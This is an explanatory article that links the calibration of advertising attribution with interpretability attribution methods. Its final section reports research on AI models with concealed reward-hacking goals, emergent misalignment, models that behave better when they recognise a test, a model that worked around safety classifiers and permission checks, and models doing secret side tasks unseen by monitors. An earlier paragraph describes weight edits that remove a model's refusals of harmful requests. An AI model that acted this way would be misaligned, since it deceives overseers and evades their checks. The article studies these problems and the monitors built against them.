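A score's usefulness as a predictor depends on how regular its error is, not on how large it is. Suppose three campaigns with equal budgets have last-click counts of 100, 200 and 300, and experiments show that they added 50, 100 and 150 conversions. Each last-click count is double the true number, so halving it gives the right answer for all three. If the campaigns had instead added 90, 20 and 150 conversions, no single factor would correct all three counts.

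The usual measure of a prediction's accuracy is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for every campaign. Halving the last-click counts in the first example gives an R² of 1. The uncorrected counts rank the campaigns perfectly, but their errors of 50, 100 and 150 give an R² of 1 − 35,000/5,000 = −6.

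Controlling for last-click counts would be a mistake when comparing individual people, since only people who saw the ad could click it. Here the experiments have already measured the effect, so the model can use anything that correlates with it, for whatever reason. Gordon and colleagues simulated campaigns in which clicking had no effect on buying. Adding click data still raised R² from 0.20 to 0.25, because the clicks reflected what kind of people had seen the ads.

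The method can also fail when campaigns that persuade more people to buy tend to have fewer buyers who would have bought anyway. A test group's total is the sum of these two numbers, so the totals look alike across campaigns and the model has little to learn from. In another simulation, R² was 0.89 when the two numbers had a correlation of 0.9 across campaigns, 0.44 when they were unrelated, and 0.02 when the correlation was −0.9.

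### Results from Meta's experiments

The researchers used 998 experiments that US advertisers ran on Meta's platforms between November 2019 and March 2020. Most measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, so the researchers counted each one separately, which gave 2,226 examples. All had at least a million people in the test group and 5,000 conversions. The table shows R² for campaigns left out of the training data, with more weight on expensive campaigns.

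| Basis of the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click count, uncorrected | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Model with settings and the test group's conversion rate | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the seven-day last-click count | 0.85 |
| Model with all inputs | 0.88 |

The last-click count is the worst predictor on its own but improves the model more than any other addition. It overstated incremental conversions by a third on average, but its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.89.

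The model needs many experiments. Its R² rose from 0.37 with 50 training examples to 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. In Kellogg Insight, Zettelmeyer suggests that platforms run thousands of experiments, while a single advertiser should run at least a handful and try a simple correction factor.

The figure of 0.88 may be slightly too high. The model uses the test group's conversion rate as an input, and the measured effect is calculated from that same rate, so chance fluctuations in it affect both the prediction and the measured effect. Gordon and colleagues expect this to matter little because the experiments were so large. The main test also seems to split the data by example, not by campaign, so the model could have learned from a campaign's page views before predicting its purchases.

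### A smaller gap in decisions

Advertisers often need to know only whether a campaign was worth its cost. Gordon and colleagues therefore called a campaign successful if its incremental conversions per dollar exceeded a threshold, and counted how often each method disagreed with the experiment. The model disagreed in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns and uncorrected last click in 12 to 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. For purchases and similar outcomes, with the threshold at the median, the model disagreed in about 12 percent of campaigns and last click in about 19 percent.

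This gap is much smaller than the gap in R² because a decision depends only on which side of the threshold an estimate falls. In the example with three campaigns, suppose a campaign has to add 80 conversions to pay for itself. The last-click counts of 100, 200 and 300 all exceed 80, so last click wrongly approves the campaign that added 50 but gets the other two right. If the threshold were 40, last click would get all three right, and its R² would still be −6.

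The R² figures also give more weight to expensive campaigns, so large errors on a few of them can lower the score considerably. The disagreement rate counts all campaigns equally and compares each with others in the same industry that measured a similar outcome.

Last click often misclassified unsuccessful campaigns as successful but rarely made the opposite mistake. The model's mistakes were more evenly split between the two kinds. An advertiser that mainly wants to avoid missing good campaigns would therefore gain little from the model, while one that wants to stop wasting money would gain more. Any method's results will sometimes differ from the experiments' results, because the experiments' own estimates are noisy.

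### New advertisers, industries and dates

When the researchers left out all of an advertiser's experiments and then predicted its results, R² fell from 0.87 to 0.72. Uncorrected last click had an R² of only 0.17 on the same task, so even an advertiser that had never run an experiment would get better predictions from the model than from last click.

They then ran a harder test that left out a whole category of campaigns. They trained one model on half of the category and another on the same number of examples from outside it, then tested both on the category's other half.

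| Campaigns to predict | R², trained inside the category | R², trained outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ads aimed at new customers | 0.806 | 0.796 |
| Campaigns from 2020 | 0.812 | 0.599 |
| Travel advertisers | 0.807 | 0.556 |
| Small advertisers | 0.855 | 0.303 |

The loss was 25 points for travel and 21.3 points for predicting 2020 campaigns from 2019 ones. The two sets of campaigns ran only a few months apart, but the 2019 ones ran in November and December, so Christmas shopping may explain part of that loss. The result for small advertisers is based on only 55 examples.

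A correction measured in one industry may not work in another. Last click overstated incremental conversions by about 20 percent in e-commerce, 50 percent in retail and 100 percent in travel. A travel company that applied the e-commerce correction would still overstate its ads' effect by about two-thirds.

Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that last-click attribution would predict as well for search ads. People on Facebook are mostly browsing, so a click followed by a purchase is better evidence that the ad mattered than it would be after a search. The right correction factor for eBay's ads on its own name would have been close to zero, and it would have changed if rivals had started bidding on the name.

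Some attribution scores need to be corrected upward and others downward. Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2026) reviews 307 studies by 54 advertisers and reports that the advertisers' rule-based models missed a median of 31 percent of the conversions Meta's ads caused. Correcting for this means multiplying by 1/(1 − 0.31), or about 1.45. Last click overstated the effect in the PIE study, where it counted clicks on Meta's ads without dividing credit with other companies. The advertisers' models divide credit among many channels and may ignore ads that people saw but did not click. Meta also has a commercial interest in showing that advertisers undervalue its ads.

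Meta now sells a similar prediction. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta's Incremental Attribution setting draws on thousands of past campaigns, so an advertiser can use it without withholding ads from anyone. Meta developed it independently of PIE and says it increased incremental conversions by an average of 46 percent in tests. If a platform uses predicted effects to choose who sees ads, the relationship the model learned may change because the audience is different. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms keep running experiments in the background to replace old training data.

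### From campaigns to touchpoints

Amazon uses PIE as part of a system that divides the credit for each purchase. An experiment on a campaign can't do this, because it measures only the campaign's total effect. Lewis and colleagues start with two scores for every touchpoint, one from last-touch attribution and one from a machine-learning model. They add up each score over a whole campaign and find the weights that best predict the experimental results. They then apply those weights to each touchpoint's scores.

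In their simplified example, the weights are 0.6 for last touch and 0.4 for the model. One customer sees a brand ad, then a product ad, and buys.

| | Last-touch credit | Model credit | Calibrated credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ad | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Later ad | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 |

The credits add up to one purchase because the weights add up to 1. If the best weights were 0.5 and 0.3, the ads would get 0.09 and 0.71, and the remaining 0.2 would represent purchases that would have happened without the ads. Amazon converts the credits into percentage shares, which removes the 0.2. The shares would be about 11 and 89 percent, almost the same as before, even though the ads had caused fewer sales.

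Amazon has run hundreds of thousands of experiments, and if these are representative, they strongly support its campaign totals. The credit it gives individual touchpoints has weaker support, because the calculation assumes that weights chosen to explain differences between campaigns also explain differences between touchpoints within a campaign. Lewis and colleagues report no experiment that tests this assumption.

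Campaign experiments do provide some indirect evidence. Suppose one campaign shows 900 videos and 100 banners and adds 92 sales, while another shows 100 videos and 900 banners and adds 28. If all videos have the same effect and all banners have the same effect, each video adds 0.1 sales and each banner adds 0.02. But if the first campaign's product was easier to sell, these results are poor evidence that videos work better. Even accurate averages don't show which of two videos persuaded a particular customer.

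Interactions between ads cause another problem. If two ads overlap, separate experiments measure what each adds while the other is running, so credits calibrated to those experiments can't predict the effect of dropping both.

TikTok faces the same problem when it divides corrected totals among smaller units, such as individual campaigns. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026), Li, Yuan and colleagues at TikTok describe a system that corrects the number of new users credited to each of the company's paid advertising channels. In the results listed, the uncorrected numbers exceeded the experimental estimates by 179 to 334 percent, while the corrected numbers ranged from 7 percent below the estimates to 10 percent above them. The researchers calibrated the system on earlier experiments and tested it on later ones, so the results are also evidence that the correction can last for a while.

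The system scores each campaign in a channel on how likely its credited users were to have joined anyway, then divides the channel's total correction among the campaigns in proportion to their scores. Suppose a channel has two campaigns, with 600 and 400 credited users, but only 300 of those 1,000 users were incremental. The system has to remove 700. If the campaigns' scores are equal, each loses 350, leaving 250 and 50. If the first campaign's score is three times the second's, they lose 525 and 175, leaving 75 and 225. Both divisions match the channel's experiment, but they rank the campaigns in opposite order. Li and colleagues therefore describe the results for smaller units as allocations, not as separate estimates of causal effects.

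Amazon makes a stronger claim for its product. Amazon Ads' *Uncover ad value across the funnel with multi-touch attribution (beta)* (2024) says the new credits identify the placements and keywords "most likely to help drive Amazon purchases". Amazon shows them beside last-touch figures, which remain the standard. Amazon Ads' *View Attribution Updates for Amazon Store ads* (2026) announced a revised last-touch rule that credits ad views that occur while shoppers are still exploring.

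Amazon could test its keyword credits by randomly switching off individual keywords and checking whether sales fall more for those with more credit. Single keywords usually produce few sales, so Amazon would have to pool many keywords with similar credits to get a clear result. Interpretability researchers can check a fast attribution score much more easily, by patching the individual component.

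## Fast attribution scores and attribution graphs checked by intervention

Activation patching takes one run of the model per component, so testing every component of a large model is slow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each one at each position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching single neurons takes far more, because there are many more of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of all the patches at once, then run real patches on the components with the largest estimated effects.

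### Estimating a patch from a gradient

The usual estimate comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives

estimated effect = (replacement value − current value) × gradient

If a patch would raise an activation by 0.5 and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For an activation made up of many numbers, the researcher multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds the results.

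The calculation needs one ordinary run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every activation and takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs. The whole calculation therefore takes about as much as four runs instead of 120,000, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

The formula assumes that the network's output changes linearly, so the effects of its components add up without interacting. Nanda found it a decent approximation for small activations, such as the output of one head, but a bad one for the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses to test by other means. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because researchers will run real patches on the flagged components and catch the false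 positives, but they won't check the components the method missed.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why important components get low scores. The first is saturation. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two words, and the first word gets 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures how well that word matches the head's query. In the clean run s is 6 and the weight is 0.998, while in the corrupted run s is −2 and the weight is 0.119. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the weight by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small. When the clean value is patched into the corrupted run instead, the gradient at −2 is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, which is nearly right.

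To correct this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every head takes less compute than two extra runs.

The second reason is cancellation. Suppose ablating a component directly lowers the logit difference by 3, but a later layer responds by adding 2.7, as happens in self-repair, so the total effect is −0.3. If the gradient-based estimate of the later layer's response is 10 percent too high, the estimated total is −3 + 2.97 = −0.03, which is ten times too small.

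The repair is to recalculate the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer:

score = (sum of the sizes of the L estimates) / (L − 1)

In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that compensates gives an estimate of 3. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.03. The score is (3 + 0 + 10 × 0.03)/11 = 0.3. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but it is high enough for the component to get a real patch. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons that this repair helped most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

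### How well the scores find large effects

Kramár and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups, and the repairs improved it further. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where a patch changes much more than one name or fact. The second repair helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

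These tests measure how well the estimates rank components. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, because they expected researchers to patch the top components anyway.

They also devised a check for components the scores had missed. The researcher patches many random subsets of the low-scoring components, then compares the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. This is a randomized experiment with thousands of treatments at once. If interactions are small, the difference estimates that component's effect, and the results together give an upper limit on the largest effect the scores missed.

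### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) deals with saturation differently. Its method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components (GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections). It averages the gradient over five blends of the two prompts instead of using the gradient at one end. In the attention example, if s moves evenly from −2 to 6, the five gradients average 0.097 and the estimated effect is −0.78, compared with a true effect of −0.88.

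Across six tasks, the EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, always more strongly than scores from a single gradient did. But their estimates of the effects were not consistently more accurate, and the single gradient ranked the full list of connections better. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50, which matter most for building a circuit.

On a task that required matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, circuits built from the single gradient reproduced none of the model's behavior until they had 1,000 connections. They lacked a connection from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. But on the name-completion task, circuits built from either the single gradient or EAP-IG leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patches soon passed 0.8.

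When the model had to name the category a word belongs to, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and neither version based on real patches did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

### The benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models, prompts and ablations. Its circuit tasks are name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks the parts of a model, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that keep between 0.1 and 100 percent of them. It then calculates two scores:

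performance score = average faithfulness over all circuit sizes

distance score = average distance between faithfulness and 1

A high performance score means that a method's circuits strongly favor the right answer, and a low distance score means that they behave like the full model. If the circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at half the sizes and 0 at the other half, the method's performance score would be 1, the same as for circuits that matched the model perfectly. Its distance score would also be 1, much worse than the 0 that a perfect match would get.

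The table gives some distance scores for methods that rank connections. Lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| A real patch for every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Single gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. Real patches did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that too few examples were used, because real patching is slow. They also note that the patches measure one connection at a time, while the benchmark removes many together, so even exact measurements of single connections may predict the result poorly.

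In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, teams improved on these results by combining methods and removing unstable connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that scored connections on repeated random samples of the prompts and dropped those whose effects switched between positive and negative. The team's full method matched or beat EAP-IG's distance score on most of the tasks it entered, but it did worse on the simpler multiple-choice questions with Llama, scoring 0.45 compared with EAP-IG's 0.14.

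*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford method that was the leader in September 2026. The method learns a ranking of components by trial and error. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, blends corrupted values into the components that rank too low to be in the circuit, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. A single step is, on average, equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. Further steps can correct that estimate because they measure what happens when many components change together.

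The method's average performance score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A faithfulness of 5.6 means that a circuit prefers the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and note that the score also gives too much weight to large circuits, so they propose a measure that rewards small circuits for getting the answer right. On that measure, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, so its advantage was much smaller.

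Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the Stanford circuits with circuits from their own interaction-aware search on 12 combinations of model and task. They attribute most of the Stanford method's higher performance score to this overshooting. The Stanford method's distance score averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their search. The Stanford circuits are therefore better at producing the right answer, but someone investigating why a model makes mistakes would need the interaction-aware circuits, which are better models of what the full network does.

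### Attribution graphs

A ranking of components doesn't show what information passes between them. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph maps how a model's learned features influence each other and its output on one prompt.

The researchers first train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, and only a few features are active at a time. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

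They then make two changes for the particular prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, and they add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Fixing the attention and normalization also makes the routes between features linear, so

direct effect of feature A on feature B's input = A's activation × total weight of the routes from A to B

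If A's activation is 4 and the routes have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, its direct effect is 1.2. The exact match with the original model is weak evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms would produce a match however poor the features were. Changing features in the original model provides better evidence.

Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025. They gave the model an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas on a path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. However, they generally suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value,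 which is a stronger intervention than removing them and could push the model into an unnatural state.

The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their detailed case studies come from these successes, so the perturbation tests support those explanations but don't show how often a graph is correct. Large error terms can hide part of the computation, and long prompts can make a graph too complicated to understand.

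Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attends to one word and not another. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, for example, it could show the model copying "Mary" to the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads led the model to copy that name rather than the other one.

### Calibrating scores in ads and networks

PIE is a model trained on advertising experiments. A counterpart for neural networks would be trained on the measured effects of patches in many networks and would learn to predict the effects of patches in new ones.

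A single correction factor wouldn't be enough. In the saturation example, the estimate must be multiplied by 45 when the gradient comes from the clean run, but by only 1.05 when it comes from the corrupted run. Last-click counts also need different corrections in different industries. A better predictor could use other information, such as whether the attention weight was close to 1, as PIE uses a campaign's settings.

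Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, come closest to such a system. They trained one neural network on 25 combinations of model and task, then used it to find circuits in 16 other combinations. It ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it about 95 percent of the time. EAP-IG, which needs no training examples, did slightly better. When the trained network was limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, about 53 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 46 percent of the circuit. EAP-IG did better on both measures.

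The comparison with PIE is loose, because Tan and colleagues trained their network on known circuits, not on measured effects. The circuits were known because other researchers had built the models to carry out known programs. Half of the 16 test models had at most 262 possible connections, while GPT-2 small has 32,491. Good results on such models wouldn't guarantee good results on an ordinary language model, where nobody knows the true circuit. Arora and colleagues do train on interventions, but they learn a new ranking for each model and task. They suggest that future work could develop a single model to predict scores for new prompts, tasks or versions of a network.

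Researchers have also tested whether a circuit found on one task works on another within the same model. Hanna and colleagues found that it usually doesn't, except when the tasks are closely related. Their circuit for naming a word's category reproduced 61 percent of GPT-2's behavior when naming a capital's country, but the capital circuit reproduced only 20 percent of its behavior when naming categories. The category circuit was much larger, which may explain why it worked on more tasks. Arora and colleagues found strong transfer in Llama between several arithmetic tasks on which the same two heads ranked highly. Transfer was better between tasks whose scores were more strongly correlated, so the correlation could help researchers predict when they can reuse a ranking.

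Arora and colleagues trained a ranking of the weight changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, then restored the top-ranked 1 percent of the model's weights to their values before those changes. On a separate set of harmful requests, the model's compliance score rose from 27 to 99 out of 100, while its score for following ordinary instructions fell only from 75 to 72. Choosing the same number of weights by a gradient score removed refusals almost as well, but instruction-following fell to 48. The two rankings would have looked about equally good if tested only on harmful requests.

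Calibration is less valuable in a network than in advertising, because a researcher who doubts a head's score can patch the head. If 1,000 heads look promising, it makes more sense to patch them all than to build a model that predicts the results. Prediction is more useful when there are too many candidates to test, as with billions of neurons or combinations of components.

The choice of calibration experiments also matters when components are changed in combination. A predictor trained on single patches could predict their effects perfectly and still fail when a researcher removes several components at once, as may have happened with real patches on Qwen. Amazon's credits have the same limitation when two ads overlap. The Stanford method avoids this by training on interventions that change many components together, but it still gives each component a fixed rank, even if the component's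 importance depends on which others are present.

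## Safety claims about hidden goals, personas and awareness of being tested

AI companies use evidence about a model's internal features to help judge whether it is safe to release, and some run monitors that read a model's activations while it works. There is enough published research to examine three claims based on this kind of evidence, which concern a goal that a model conceals, a feature that seems to represent a malicious character, and a model's ability to recognize a test.

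### Finding a goal that researchers had planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal what it was doing.

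The other five flaws served as a control. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to exploit flaws that its training text merely described. The model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a more general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the goal.

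Learned features helped some of the successful teams. These teams looked for features that were active when the model behaved oddly, then read the training texts that activated the same features and found the invented documents about reward models. The teams didn't need to know whether the features caused the odd behavior, because the documents confirmed the answer.

The game doesn't show how much the features contributed. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the lack of either could explain why it failed. Separating the two would take some teams with only the weights and others with only the data, just as separating the effects of two ads takes four groups, which see neither ad, only the first, only the second, or both. Only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain the difference.

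In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues compared eight auditing methods, this time knowing the model's hidden goal. One method required neither the training data nor the model's activations. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and its text revealed information it had learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant. Anthropic later listed this technique in a system card, its report on a new model's tests, as one way it investigates whether a model recognizes when it is being tested.

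All four teams examined the same model, so the game also can't show how often they would have reported a hidden goal in a model that had none.

### A feature for a toxic persona

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a specialized dataset. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. (This is a different team from the one that mapped GPT-2's name-completion circuit.)

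They first showed that other kinds of bad data have the same effect. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect, so the cause was the content of the data rather than the extra training.

To look inside the model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. It produced 2.1 million features from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They kept the 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each one by steering:

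new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push, which is negative to weaken the feature. The later layers recompute after the push, so steering measures a total effect. The researchers used the strongest push that left at most 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

They ended up with ten features that strongly controlled misbehavior. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer of them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes the same two-way test in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

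This is good evidence that the feature can control the behavior. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning produced the behavior through that feature, because weakening the feature might offset a change that fine-tuning made elsewhere. The researchers also chose how strongly to push the feature based on how much incoherence the push caused, not on how much fine-tuning had raised the feature. A more direct test would return the feature to its level in the original model and measure how much of the misbehavior disappears.

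There is also direct evidence that the toxic persona isn't the whole explanation. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did. None of the ten features reproduced the mix of misbehavior seen in any fine-tuned model. The ten directions also resemble each other more than random ones do, so pushing along one partly pushes along the others. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features work together may require studying whole circuits.

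### Suppressing signs that a model recognizes a test

Developers often test a model in staged scenarios that give it a chance to misbehave. The model may recognize the scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well only for that reason. This awareness may appear in the model's output or only in its activations.

Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its "most aligned" model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to check this by suppressing the model's internal signs of that awareness, both in staged scenarios and in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

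According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic steered against features like these and against directions built from pairs of prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of telling the model in one prompt that what follows is a fictional scenario and in the other that it is real. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction to subtract.

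Suppression made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. On alignment tests where the unmodified model's rate of misbehavior had dropped to 0, suppression raised the rate to roughly 8 percent. The original score of 0 therefore did not reliably predict what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can disrupt it, so Anthropic also steered along randomly chosen features for comparison. This control can rule out general damage, but not the possibility that a feature for "AI safety" carries some of the model's caution as well as its recognition of tests. If it does, subtracting the feature could make the model behave worse than it would in a real situation, and the 8 percent figure would be too high. The figure could instead be too low if some signs of awareness survived the suppression.

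One way to check is to steer against the same features in ordinary conversations that the model already treats as real. If misbehavior rises there too, the features must do more than detect tests.

### What the 2026 system cards add

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. For Claude Opus 4.7 it used the same three prompt-based directions, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company says it withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three families of scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often said it recognized them.

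In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behavior. Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements for Claude Mythos 5 because it had found that the model often recognized tests without saying so.

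An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, 43 percent of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong critique that includes these figures, argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

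The criticism is fair, because the score has the same limitation as eBay's attributed sales. It shows that awareness was present and seemed connected to a choice, but not what the model would have chosen without that awareness. Finding that out requires an intervention, and a simple one is to change the prompt.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published the same month, peralice (2026) did this informally with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The model often cheated on one task, but adding a line to the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57 to 53 percent.

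The 27-point difference is a total effect, and measuring it requires no assumptions about which features represent awareness. But it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative. The added line is also blunter than anything in a normal test. The 34 percent already reflects whatever suspicions the model had without being told, so the experiment can't show how much it would cheat if it had no suspicions.

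### Evidence for a monitor

A company can use a feature to watch for bad behavior, to fix it, or to argue that it is absent, and each use needs different evidence.

A monitor needs a signal that predicts bad behavior in new conditions, even if the signal doesn't cause that behavior. After calibration, last-click counts predicted the results of Meta's experiments well, although clicks needn't cause purchases.

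By this standard, the toxic persona feature is promising. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in OpenAI's study. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0 on the misalignment test. Misbehavior appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model OpenAI trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0 on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

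The programming result is the most valuable because it involved a new kind of bad training. The perfect separation is less surprising, since the researchers had used some of the same models to choose the feature. They also describe their task as fairly easy because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, an automated grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Longer training could change the model's internal representations enough to require new features.

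The features from the hidden-goal audit would make a poorer monitor. They respond to text about flaws in reward models, so they might set off a false alarm whenever a user asks an innocent question about the subject. Developers can use signals of evaluation awareness to decide which test results to distrust, but these signals don't show that the model is about to misbehave.

A monitor for deployed models also has to find very rare events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.01 percent, and a monitor catches 95 percent of real cases but also flags 1 percent of harmless completions. A second reviewer then examines everything flagged, keeping 95 percent of the real cases and clearing 99 percent of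 the false alarms. For a million completions, the numbers are:

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 0 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 9,999 |
| Kept by the reviewer | 90 | 100 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the monitor's alerts are real, but nearly half of the alerts the reviewer keeps are real. This is a reason to combine a check that takes few resources with checks that take more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal use. It starts with probes that read activations, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. If the later stages receive only what the probes flag, the system can't catch anything the probes miss. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current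 internal traffic.

Monitors that read activations have become more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

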